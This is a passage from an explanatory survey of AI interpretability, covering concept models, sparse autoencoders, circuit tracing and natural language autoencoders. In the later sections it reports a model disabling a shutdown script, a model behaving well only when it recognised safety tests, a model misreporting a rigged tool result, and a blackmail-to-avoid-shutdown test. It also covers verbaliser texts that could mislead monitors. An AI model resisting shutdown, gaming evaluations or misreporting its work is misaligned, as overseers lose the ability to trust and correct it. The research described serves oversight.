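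The same effect limits what explanations can show. Suppose a lender has records of 1,000 past borrowers with stable jobs. Of these, 960 have either both low debt and a home or neither. Another 20 have low debt but no home, 20 own a home but have high debt, and half of each group of 20 repaid. One scorecard approves people with low debt, and another approves home owners. Each misjudges 20 of these 40 borrowers, and they agree on the other 960, so they are equally accurate. But only the second would give a loan to a home owner with high debt. "We refused you because of your debt" is faithful to the first scorecard, but nothing in the data explains why the lender chose that scorecard.

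This problem also affects readable models. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) points out that additive models with similar accuracy can differ substantially in structure. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) describes this variety as an opportunity, because people can choose a fairer or simpler model. According to *VAR*, programs can now list the entire Rashomon set (all the models with similarly good accuracy) for decision trees and additive models. A lender could use such a list to check whether every model in the set would refuse an applicant or only the one it chose.

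### Concept bottlenecks

A scorecard can't classify photographs, because a single pixel means nothing by itself. In a concept bottleneck model, a neural network first estimates whether each of a list of named concepts is present, such as "black wings" in a picture of a bird. A second stage predicts the species from those estimates. Training requires pictures labelled with the concepts as well as the species.

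The user can also correct the concepts, as Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) explains in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*. A radiologist who sees bone spurs on an X-ray can set that concept to "present", and the second stage recalculates the diagnosis. Such corrections test whether the model uses its concepts as an expert would.

The weakness of these models is that a concept can carry information its name doesn't mention, which researchers call leakage. Suppose the first stage gives "black wings" a value of 0.91 for crows and 0.97 for blackbirds. Both values mean "yes", but the second stage can learn to tell the species apart by the decimals. Formally, a concept leaks information about the answer if

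I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y),

where C is the true concept, Ĉ is the model's version of it, Y is the correct answer, and I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) notes that leakage is weaker with yes-or-no concepts but still occurs.

*Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports leakage for four designs, each trained once. The average excess information about the answer was 0.052 for an ordinary bottleneck, 0.098 and 0.108 for two designs with richer concept representations, and 0.002 for the fourth. The fourth design's concepts leak almost nothing because it predicts the answer from the image instead of from them, so a low leakage score doesn't make a model readable.

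Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is useful. Lists of concepts are usually incomplete, and a model that must recognise reptiles without a concept for "scales" will do badly unless it gets the missing information some other way. He proposes training models to stay accurate when a user corrects all the concepts, and shows that leaky models can then be both accurate and correctable. He adds that with an incomplete list even a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions, but this doesn't seem to follow. If the second stage receives only strict yes-or-no values for the concepts, those values fully determine its answer, even if the answer is often wrong. Leakage improves the answer by making it depend on information the user can't see.

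### A language model with named concepts

The company Guide Labs has applied this idea to language models in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026). Its model, Steerling-8B, has 8 billion parameters and learned by filling in hidden words in 1.35 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of text. Just before the output, a concept module splits the activations h into three parts:

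h = k + u + ε.

The first part, k, is a weighted sum of about 33,700 named concepts. The second, u, is a weighted sum of about three times as many unnamed concepts that the model forms during training, and ε is the remainder. The model's last step is linear, so the score for each possible next word is exactly the sum of the contributions from the concepts and the remainder. If "consumer credit" contributes 2 points to the score for "loan", switching that concept off and holding the rest fixed lowers the score by 2.

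Guide Labs made the list of concepts by having a language model tag 44 million passages, sorting the tags into clusters, and having the language model name each cluster. In a blind test on 34 concepts, people rated how well different names fitted words typical of each concept. The language model's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, names written by other people averaged 3.50, and names of similar but different concepts averaged 2.72.

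Madsen and colleagues set two conditions for a faithful attribution. *Agreement* means that the attribution predicts the effect of an intervention to within a stated tolerance. *Validity* means that the intervention puts the model in a kind of situation that its training covered. The concept module guarantees agreement by simple arithmetic. Hiding an input word to measure its effect is valid because the model was trained on many texts with hidden words.

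But Madsen and colleagues score input words with integrated gradients, using the marker for a hidden word as the baseline. The path from the marker to the actual word passes through blends of the two. The model was trained on both endpoints but not on the blends, so this method probably doesn't meet their own condition.

Validity mattered in practice. When researchers pushed an early version of the model towards a concept by altering its internal layers, about a third of the concepts they tried never became active, however hard they pushed. The model's training had not included such pushes, and adding four short phases of training with them improved the results.

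The table compares Steerling's average test scores, in percent, with those of open models of similar size from 2023 to 2025.

| Model | Base model, seven tests | After instruction training, six tests |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Madsen and colleagues stress that the other models used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. The models also differ in their data and design, so the table can't show how much of the gap is due to the concept module. Madsen and colleagues therefore trained smaller models with and without the module, over three orders of magnitude of computing power. They conclude that the module lowers performance by the same small amount at every size. However, the module made up 89% of the parameters in the smallest models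 and only 4% in Steerling. They concede that this probably makes performance seem to improve faster with size than it will in larger models.

They also gave up some interpretability for performance by keeping the remainder ε. Without it, every output would be traceable to concepts, but the model performed much worse in a trial. In the instruction-trained model, concepts account for 89% of the contributions to the output. This figure combines named and unnamed concepts, so it doesn't show how much of an answer comes from concepts a person could read. The overlap between the two kinds of concept also increased during instruction training.

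Leakage remains possible too. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" concept that also carries information about gender. The attribution would correctly predict what happens when someone weakens the concept, but its name would mislead them. None of the paper's four measures of interpretability tests for this directly.

The module also shows only the last step. If Steerling writes "loan" because "consumer credit" is active, a reader still doesn't know how the other 96% of the parameters produced that concept. Madsen and colleagues reply that they promise answers to specific questions, "not a global claim about every neuron". They respond to the Rashomon problem by fixing the list of named concepts before training, so every training run yields explanations in the same vocabulary. Two runs could still use different concepts from the list to produce the same answer.

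### Removing most of the connections

OpenAI has tried to make the whole computation readable. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest parameters to zero. In the sparsest models, about one parameter in a thousand was nonzero. Each internal unit then has only a few connections, so the model is less likely to spread one concept over many units.

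For each of 20 simple tasks, the researchers searched for the smallest part of the model, or circuit, that could do the task with every other unit frozen at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall performance. In one task, the model has to end text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, and the circuit for this has only nine connections. One unit detects the opening mark, another registers whether it is single or double, and a later step copies that information to the end of the text.

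Another circuit determines how many brackets the model closes at the end of a list. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. The model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. This is good evidence for the explanation, because the researchers used it to predict a failure that nobody had been looking for.

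Gao and colleagues interpreted three circuits by hand, which they chose because they looked simple, and each took about a day. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models of the same ability. A later paper, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that a substantial fraction of the surviving parameters can be explained one at a time, a far larger share than in ordinary models. But even if someone explained every parameter, they would still have to work out how the parameters combine to produce a complicated behaviour.

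The companies behind the strongest deployed language models use neither of these approaches, and Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to perform as well as those models. Rudin's claim that readability need not reduce performance is much weaker for language models, because she made it mainly about tables of meaningful features. Her milder proposal would still make sense, since a company could report how much performance a readable version of its model would lose.

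Gao and colleagues suggest two ways to make sparse models useful anyway. One is to build them up to the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, and look for patterns that also occur in ordinary models. The other is to train a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate between their activations, and to concentrate on a narrow but important behaviour such as deception. In an early trial, they changed the sparse model's unit for quotation mark type from double to single and translated the change into the ordinary model, which then became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. The sparse model is a surrogate here, so Rudin's warning about imitations applies, but the bridges let researchers check explanations drawn from it by intervening on the original.

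## Tracing the computation inside the model

Companies don't build their strongest language models to be readable, so researchers have to work backwards from a model's activations to learn how it reached an answer. In this work, called mechanistic interpretability, they try to find out what information the activations contain, whether the model uses it, and which parts of the model pass it on.

### Reading information off with probes

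A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict some property of the input from a larger model's activations. Most probes are linear:

p = σ(w · x + b).

Here x is the list of activations at one layer, w is a list of weights, one for each activation, b is a constant, and σ turns the result into a probability. To test whether a language model's activations encode that a text is about Texas, a researcher labels thousands of passages "Texas" or "not Texas" and records the activations on each. The researcher then fits w and b on some of the passages and tests the probe on the rest.

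If the probe succeeds, the activations contain the information, but the model may not use it. Suppose again that everyone with high debt lives on the same street and nobody else does. A probe could tell from the lender's network, without error, whether an applicant lives on that street, even though the network never received an address, because the applicants with high debt are exactly the ones who live there.

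A probe also finds only the property it was trained to find. The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic's researchers introduced in 2026, doesn't need a property chosen in advance. A Jacobian is a matrix of derivatives, which here measures how small changes in one layer's activations affect the later computation. The lens averages these matrices over many positions in many texts and uses the average to convert a layer's activations into a list of candidate words. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that groups similar activations, fits a separate matrix to each group, and mostly discards the groups that give poor readings. Even a good reading shows only what the model represents, not whether the model uses it.

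### Splitting activations into internal features

Many neurons, the units that each compute one number, appear to respond to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to find concepts by looking at single neurons. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction spread over many neurons.

Two neurons can hold three concepts in this way if the network represents the concepts as (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). When only the first concept is active, a reading along its own direction gives 1, and a reading along either of the others gives −0.5. Discarding negative readings leaves the right concept. When two concepts are active, their readings drop to 0.5 each, and when all three are active, the vectors cancel and every reading is 0. Superposition therefore works only if few concepts are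 active at once.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to undo this packing. It rewrites the activations x as a long list of internal features a, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the activations from that list:

a = max(0, Wx + b), x̂ = Va + c.

Training adjusts W, V, b and c to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ aᵢ.

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activations x̂, and the second penalises using many features or using them strongly. A larger λ gives shorter lists of features but worse reconstructions. Training does not specify which concepts the features should represent. Afterwards, a person or a language model reads the texts that activate a feature most and labels the feature, for example as "Texas".

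In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024), Bushnaq estimated that replacing one layer's activations with a good autoencoder's reconstruction usually reduces a language model's performance to that of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. He extrapolated this figure from general trends, and autoencoders may have improved since.

An autoencoder describes the network's state at one point, while a transcoder imitates a step of the calculation. Language models alternate between attention layers, which move information from one word to another, and MLP layers (multi-layer perceptrons), which process the information at each word. A transcoder receives the input of an MLP layer and learns to predict its output, so its loss is

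‖MLP(x) − ŷ‖² + λ Σ aᵢ.

*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) compared transcoders with autoencoders in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. The transcoders did at least as well on sparsity, faithfulness and interpretability. Transcoders also make a calculation easier to follow, because a researcher can use multiplication to work out how much one feature adds to the next, without going through the original layer.

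### Swapping internal states

Activation patching tests whether a model uses a particular internal state. A researcher runs the model on one input and saves an activation, then runs the model on a second input and replaces the same activation with the saved value. If the output moves towards the output for the first input, the activation carries information that affects the output.

In the lender's network, copying the internal unit h from the approved applicant (score 70) into the refused applicant with a stable job (score 30) has the same effect as forcing h to 1, which raised her score to 60. A common way to report the result is the share of the gap that the patch closes:

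(patched − original) / (donor − original) = (60 − 30) / (70 − 30) = 75%.

With a language model, the researcher can repeat this for each layer and each word to find where a piece of information matters. Ablation, a related technique, sets the activation to zero or to its average. Both techniques can put the model into a state that never occurs naturally. For example, no real applicant with high debt has h = 1, so the score of 60 reflects how the network works but doesn't describe any possible applicant.

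### The capital of the state containing Dallas

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) combined these techniques to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". A person would probably first recall that Dallas is in Texas, then that the capital of Texas is Austin. The model might do the same, or it might have memorised the answer from a similar sentence in its training data. The output alone doesn't show which happened.

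Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, set out the method in detail. They begin with a surrogate in which a cross-layer transcoder replaces the MLP layers. Each of its features reads from one layer and can write to all later ones. The loss is

Σₗ ‖yₗ − ŷₗ‖² + λ Σᵢ tanh(c · ‖Wᵢ‖ · aᵢ),

where yₗ is the real output of layer l, ŷₗ is the imitation, Wᵢ contains everything that feature i writes, and c is a constant. Because tanh levels off at 1, the penalty comes close to counting the active features instead of adding up their strengths. For Claude 3.5 Haiku the transcoder had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active at any one token.

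For each prompt, the researchers then correct the surrogate until its activations match the original's exactly. They add "error nodes", which contain whatever the features failed to reproduce, and they copy the attention patterns (which earlier words the model draws on at each point) from the original. With these fixed, the input to each feature is a simple sum, and the contribution of a source feature s to a target feature t is

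A(s → t) = aₛ · w(s → t),

the source's activity times the strength of the connection. The features and contributions form an attribution graph. Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so software removes those with little influence on the output, and people group similar features under a label.

In the Dallas graph, "Dallas" features feed "Texas" features, and "capital" features feed features that promote saying a capital. The "Texas" features and the features that promote saying a capital both feed "say Austin". The graph also contains a path from Dallas to Austin that bypasses Texas.

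Lindsey and colleagues treat such a graph as a hypothesis. To test it, they intervened on the original model.

| Intervention | Result |
|---|---|
| Suppress "Dallas" | "Texas" and "say Austin" weaken, "say a capital" hardly changes, and the model names other state capitals |
| Suppress "capital" | "Say a capital" and "say Austin" weaken, and "Texas" hardly changes |
| Suppress "say a capital" | The model continues with something other than a capital |
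| Suppress "Texas" and activate "California" | The model answers "Sacramento" |

They had found the "California" features by running the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas.

### Why the swap is better evidence than the graph

The corrected surrogate must give the same output as the original model on this prompt, because the error nodes make up any difference. Its answer of "Austin" is therefore not evidence that the graph is right. Even a transcoder that reproduced every layer's output could compute it differently from the original model.

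Replacing Texas with California in the middle of the calculation changed the model's answer from "Austin" to "Sacramento". If the model had only memorised "Austin" as the answer for Dallas, the swap should have made no difference. The change is strong evidence that a later part of the model takes a state and produces its capital. It doesn't show how much the memorised link between Dallas and Austin contributed to the original answer, since both methods produce "Austin".

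Some of the other tests are weaker than they look. The researchers hold activations fixed up to a chosen layer, so effects on features before that layer automatically agree with the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output. They also label the features before measuring anything, so they can't fit the labels to the results. But Ameisen and colleagues report that they usually try several layers and use the one with the largest effect. They also suppress a feature by setting it to a negative multiple of its normal value, which may be a state the model never reaches by itself and is a reason for caution under the validity condition that Madsen and colleagues set for Steerling. When Lindsey and colleagues swapped in places that weren't American states, they sometimes needed much stronger interventions to change the answer.

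Interventions can also confirm a surprising graph. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. Lindsey and colleagues had expected it to find the rhyme only when it reached the last word. When they suppressed these features and activated one for "green", the probabilities for the last word changed, but only if they intervened at the line break. They found such planned words in about half the poems they examined.

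Experiments only partly confirmed the graph for 36 + 59, in which one pathway works out the last digit while others estimate the size of the sum. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it were adding 9 and 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the final 9 should have given 92, because 6 and 6 make 12, but the model answered 91. The two kinds of pathway are probably real, since suppressing one left the other mostly intact, but the account of what happens within them is too simple to predict the answers.

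### How much the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried and published only the successful cases. Even in those, they captured only a small part of what the model was doing.

Much of the gap comes from the surrogate. Ameisen and colleagues tested one without error nodes on a small 18-layer model, using text that the model predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. The surrogate chose the same next token as the model half the time. Their largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%. In one example graph from the 18-layer model, 61% of the influence on the output ran from the prompt entirely through features, and the rest passed through at least one error node. A more lenient score, which gives credit for partly explained paths, was 80%.

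Sometimes the graph leaves out the part that matters. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a request for malware written in scrambled letters, but Ameisen and colleagues couldn't trace where the refusal came from, because almost everything in the graph at the scrambled words was an error node. In another case, the model was asked which year the Second World War ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The graph showed that it answered "B" because a feature marked B as the correct option, but not how it knew that 1945 was correct. That step depended on attention, which the method copies from the original model without explaining it. In July 2025, Anthropic published an extension that explains attention patterns through interactions between features.

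The graphs also show only active features, although a feature's inactivity can determine the answer. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for familiar names switch off "can't answer" features. To explain why the model made up an answer about someone it had no information about, a researcher has to know to look for the "can't answer" features and find out why they were inactive.

To measure how well the graphs predict the effects of interventions in general, Ameisen and colleagues suppressed features in the 18-layer model and compared the effects on later features with the influence the graph assigned. The rank correlation was 0.72. They also made the same change in the surrogate and the original model. One layer later, the effects in the two models had similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers.

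The cross-layer design can hide steps. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a surrogate with a separate transcoder for each layer contained a chain of seven "Copenhagen" features. The cross-layer version merged them into features at the first layer. This makes the graph much easier to read, but if the original model builds up "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" in alternating steps, as the separate transcoders suggest, the simpler graph is unfaithful.

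Reading a graph also takes a lot of work. Hundreds of features and tens of thousands of connections often remain after the software has removed the minor connections. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping of features but found no method that was good enough. Labels can be wrong even in arithmetic, where a researcher can check every possible case. Working only from example texts, Ameisen and colleagues labelled one feature "the sum ends in 5" when it actually meant "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9". Features can also be narrower than their labels suggest. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and no single feature was active for all twelve.

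Outsiders can't repeat the experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku, because Anthropic hasn't released its parameters. But several groups have rebuilt the method. A report published on Neuronpedia, a site for sharing interpretability work, describes a free software library that supports small open models such as Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B.

### When several circuits pass the same tests

Suppose two identical units in the lender's network each add 15 points when an applicant has both a stable job and low debt. Without one of these units, the approved applicant scores 55 instead of 70, which is still above the threshold of 50, and the other three kinds of applicant score the same. A circuit that contains either unit alone therefore reproduces all four decisions, and a researcher who finds one such circuit could reasonably report having found the mechanism. A researcher who switches off each unit separately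 might conclude that neither matters, although switching off both reduces the approved applicant's score to 40 and reverses the decision.

In statistics, an explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that fits the evidence. Maxime Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether circuits are identifiable in this sense. They trained small networks on simple logical functions so that they could check every candidate explanation. Several circuits reproduced the same behaviour, and several interpretations fitted the same circuit. The lender's unit h can likewise be described equally well as "both are 1", "A times B" or "the smaller of A and B", because A and B are always 0 or 1.

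The strictest common standard for claiming that a network carries out a particular algorithm is causal abstraction, which Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed for neural networks. The researcher writes down an algorithm g with an intermediate variable V and states which part N of the network f corresponds to V. Swapping the value of N in the network must then have the same effect as swapping the value of V in the algorithm:

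f(x, with N set to N(x′)) = g(x, with V set to V(x′)) for all inputs x and x′.

Here N(x′) is the value that N has when the network processes x′, and V(x′) is the corresponding value in the algorithm.

This requires much more than correct outputs, because two different algorithms can give all four of the lender's scores correctly. One checks whether the applicant has both a stable job and low debt and, if so, adds a bonus of 30 to the separate points for each. The other first works out what low debt is worth, 40 points with a stable job and 10 without, and then adds that amount if the debt is low.

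An applicant with neither advantage scores 10. If we copy in the intermediate value from the approved applicant, the algorithm with the bonus gives 40. The other algorithm still gives 10, because the copied value makes low debt worth 40 points and this applicant has high debt. Copying h in the network with a single unit gives 40. The algorithm with the bonus also matches the network on the other fifteen possible swaps, so it is a causal abstraction of the network. The other algorithm is not, at least if h is supposed to hold its intermediate value.

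For the Dallas prompt, the algorithm would be "find the state, then name its capital". A full test would put every state's features into every prompt of this kind and check that the model names the right capital each time. Lindsey and colleagues tried only a few of these swaps, including the one to California. Even if the model passed them all, that would not prove that no other algorithm fits. Méloux and colleagues found networks for which several algorithms met the standard, and single algorithms that matched more than one part of the same network.

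Someone who only wants to predict the effect of a swap can use any algorithm that has passed tests with that kind of swap. But an engineer who wants to remove the lender's bonus needs to know about both units.

### Whether full understanding is feasible

On 1 December 2025, the interpretability team at Google DeepMind announced that it had stopped aiming for a complete account of how networks work. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) wrote that even a nearly complete account still felt "far out of reach". The team now chooses practical problems in AI safety, measures its progress on them, and tries the simplest methods first.

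Nanda's team turned to pragmatic interpretability partly because of its experience with sparse autoencoders. The team spent much of 2024 on them, partly on making their reconstructions more accurate, without learning whether greater accuracy made them more useful. When the team tried them on practical tasks, the results were mixed. It had predicted that probes built on a few sparse features would cope better with unfamiliar kinds of data, but they mostly did not. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said that autoencoders are good for finding things nobody expected, but that simpler tools do better when researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change.

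Nanda and colleagues' main example comes from Anthropic. In safety tests before its release, Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved 0% of the time, but it had become much better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers compared its activations on prompts about being in a test with those on prompts about talking to a real user, and subtracted the difference while the model ran. The rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%. This is good evidence, obtained without tracing a circuit, that the perfect score depended partly on the model recognising the tests.

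The simplest method is sometimes to read the model's written reasoning and test changes to its prompt, without examining activations. Nanda and colleagues investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro, while working through a set of maths problems, sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. They suspected from its written reasoning that two conflicting instructions had confused it. When they added to the prompt that shutdown took absolute precedence, the model always complied.

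Critics replied under the post that important discoveries tend to come from curiosity, and that Newton or Darwin could not have said beforehand what their theories would be good for. Nanda and colleagues concede that this might be true. They want some researchers to continue the ambitious programme and can't rule out that it would succeed with more time. But according to Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him, Nanda thinks the most ambitious version is "probably dead".

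Anthropic's team, which had developed attribution graphs, described a similar change a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, dated 3 December 2026, Lindsey wrote that the team had moved from trying to fully understand mechanisms towards work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. His reasons have more to do with urgency than with disappointment. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who monitor only the text may miss more. Models have also attacked real computer systems, and researchers need to find out why.

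Between these two announcements, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the startup Goodfire, argued that the ambitious programme had better prospects than almost anyone thought. His *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) claims that researchers misread the original evidence for superposition, some of which he had helped to find. The most famous example was a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to *Media Monitor*'s (2026) summary of reporting by *MIT Technology Review*, Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects a V shape common to both. Almost none of the neurons in the network's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% were after he retrained it with later design improvements, keeping the size and data the same.

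Cammarata makes a similar claim about language models. In preliminary checks of the open model Qwen3-32B, he treated the positive and negative sides of each neuron separately. About 90% of these sides had one main job, 7% had two related ones, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons in a language model. He thinks most apparent mixtures are concepts that grew step by step. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", came to detect "diy", and then responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He calls this a working hypothesis and says the percentages depend on how broadly one defines a single job.

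In a follow-up study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations each time another open model ran, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron they studied. A language model using these descriptions could distinguish passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

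Both results have limitations. A description as crude as "something about Colorado" might be enough to distinguish the right passages from random ones, so a harder test would use passages that nearly activate the neuron. Bushnaq's warning about autoencoders applies here too, because a small rise in loss can correspond to a large drop in ability. Tigges and colleagues also accept that some neurons do have unrelated functions.

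Reactions to Cammarata's essay varied widely. According to *Media Monitor*, one researcher called it the most important AI paper of the year, while Chris Potts of Stanford University thought it was little more than a hunch and made none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of the best models' workings. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the pseudonymous writer testingthewaters (2026) praised both Goodfire texts but noted that nobody outside the leading companies can tell whether the findings apply to those companies' models, because the designs are secret.

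If Cammarata is right, researchers could trace neurons in the original model without transcoders or error nodes. They would still have to explain attention, and they could still find two circuits that pass the same tests, as in the lender's network with two bonus units, where every neuron is fully interpretable.

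## Turning internal states into sentences

Even a good attribution graph can leave a researcher with hundreds of internal features to label and connect. Anthropic's researchers have since built a tool, called a natural language autoencoder, that avoids this work by describing an activation in ordinary English. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) explains how the tool works and what the researchers learned with it about Claude Opus 4.6, a large commercial model. The descriptions have helped the researchers find real faults, although many statements in the descriptions are false.

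### From activation to text and back

A natural language autoencoder works like a sparse autoencoder, but with text in place of the list of features. It consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The *verbaliser* receives an activation h in its prompt, where the numbers for a word would normally go, and writes four or five short passages about it. The *reconstructor* receives only this text and calculates an estimate ĥ of the original activation.

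Training adjusts both models to minimise the reconstruction error,

L = E‖h − ĥ‖²,

which is the squared distance between the activation and the estimate, averaged over many activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − L / E‖h − h̄‖²,

where h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always returns the average scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1.

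Suppose the activation at one layer of the lender's network is just two numbers, A for a stable job and B for low debt, and the four kinds of applicant are equally common. If the verbaliser writes only about the job, the reconstructor gets A right but its best estimate of B is 0.5, so the FVE is 0.5. If the verbaliser also writes about debt, the FVE is 1.

Training begins with a warm start, because an untrained verbaliser writes nonsense when given an activation in place of a word. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and guess what a language model would be thinking about at the end of each. The verbaliser and the reconstructor first learn from these guesses, which brings the FVE to about 0.3 to 0.4. The verbaliser then writes its own descriptions, and training makes those that led to a smaller reconstruction error more likely. Meanwhile, the reconstructor learns to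 rebuild activations from these descriptions. The finished autoencoders reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

The loss does not require the text to be true, because it only compares one list of numbers with another. The lender's verbaliser could write "high debt" whenever debt is low and "low debt" whenever it is high. The reconstructor would learn to reverse the two, and the FVE would still be 1. Denamganaï (2026) proves in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* that, in general, a consistent relabelling of the texts can leave every reconstruction score unchanged while misleading anyone who reads the words literally. The verbaliser could also add that the applicant was born in Dallas, and the reconstructor would learn to ignore it.

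The warm start and a penalty that keeps the verbaliser close to the style it learned there keep the text readable. In early experiments without a warm start, some verbalisers drifted into garbled text while the FVE rose. To check the finished verbalisers for hidden codes, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so the reconstructor seems to rely on what the words mean. But if a verbaliser swapped "high" and "low", the swap could survive translation. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) ran artificial tests where every fact was known. In all five runs with standard training, the reconstructor depended on some false wordings.

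### Four cases and their checks

The first case is the couplet about the carrot, in which Claude 3.5 Haiku had planned its rhyme in advance. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the same first line. At the line break, the verbaliser's text kept returning to a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations, and took the difference Δ. They then ran the model again and changed its activation at the line break to

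h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖,

where α sets the strength of the push. When the push was strong enough, the most common endings were "mouse" and "house". This worked only about half the time, and some lines came out odd, such as one about "a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the whole activation with the one rebuilt from the edited text had no effect on Opus 4.6. It did work on Claude 3.5 Haiku, at the layer where earlier research had located the planning.

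The second case led researchers to a fault in the training data. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one conversation, the verbaliser mentioned Russian before the user mentioned vodka, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". In five such conversations, the descriptions mentioned the language of the eventual reply well before it began, and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages. The researchers suspected that someone had translated training prompts into English but left the responses in the original language, and they later found such data. Proving that these data caused the replies would require retraining the model without them. Still, the descriptions led to a correct guess about something outside the model, which is stronger evidence than if they had only sounded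 plausible.

In the third case, a user told the model to use a calculation tool to work out a sum. The answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Opus 4.6 answered 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The verbaliser's descriptions suggested that the model had relied on an answer it worked out beforehand. An attribution graph supported this, because features for "ends with 91" were active while the model read the problem, and the final answer drew on them more than on the tool's result. The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the wrongly reported result, not before it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore think the model registered the mismatch but had not planned to deceive anyone.

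The fourth case is the hardest to check. In a safety test, Opus 4.6 could have blackmailed an engineer who was about to shut it down, but did not. Its response didn't mention being tested, but the verbaliser's output included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Since nobody can observe a model's beliefs directly, the researchers changed things that should affect them. They compared tests with real use, pushed the model's activations towards or away from awareness of testing, and rewrote test prompts to be more realistic. For each transcript, they read the verbaliser's descriptions at 50 random points and counted the transcript as "aware" if any mentioned a test.

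The rate mostly varied as expected. It exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 sets of tests, and on seven of those the model never mentioned being tested. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a rate of 26% on a well-known set of programming problems and below 1% in ordinary conversations. These figures are useful for comparing tests, but they don't measure how often the model believed it was being tested. In the blackmail test, the rate was lower than the share of transcripts in which the model openly wrote that it suspected a test. The method also flagged two of 50 real programming sessions, and both were about designing tests, so it can respond to testing as a topic as well as to suspicion.

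### Which statements to believe

Researchers can check a verbaliser's claims about the input by reading the input. Given a passage about Korean historical records, the verbaliser for Opus 4.6 named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders to Initialization?* (Zhang and Turner, 2026) quotes Anthropic's finding that 64% of this verbaliser's claims about themes were right, compared with 28% of those about particular people or things and 24% of those about details.

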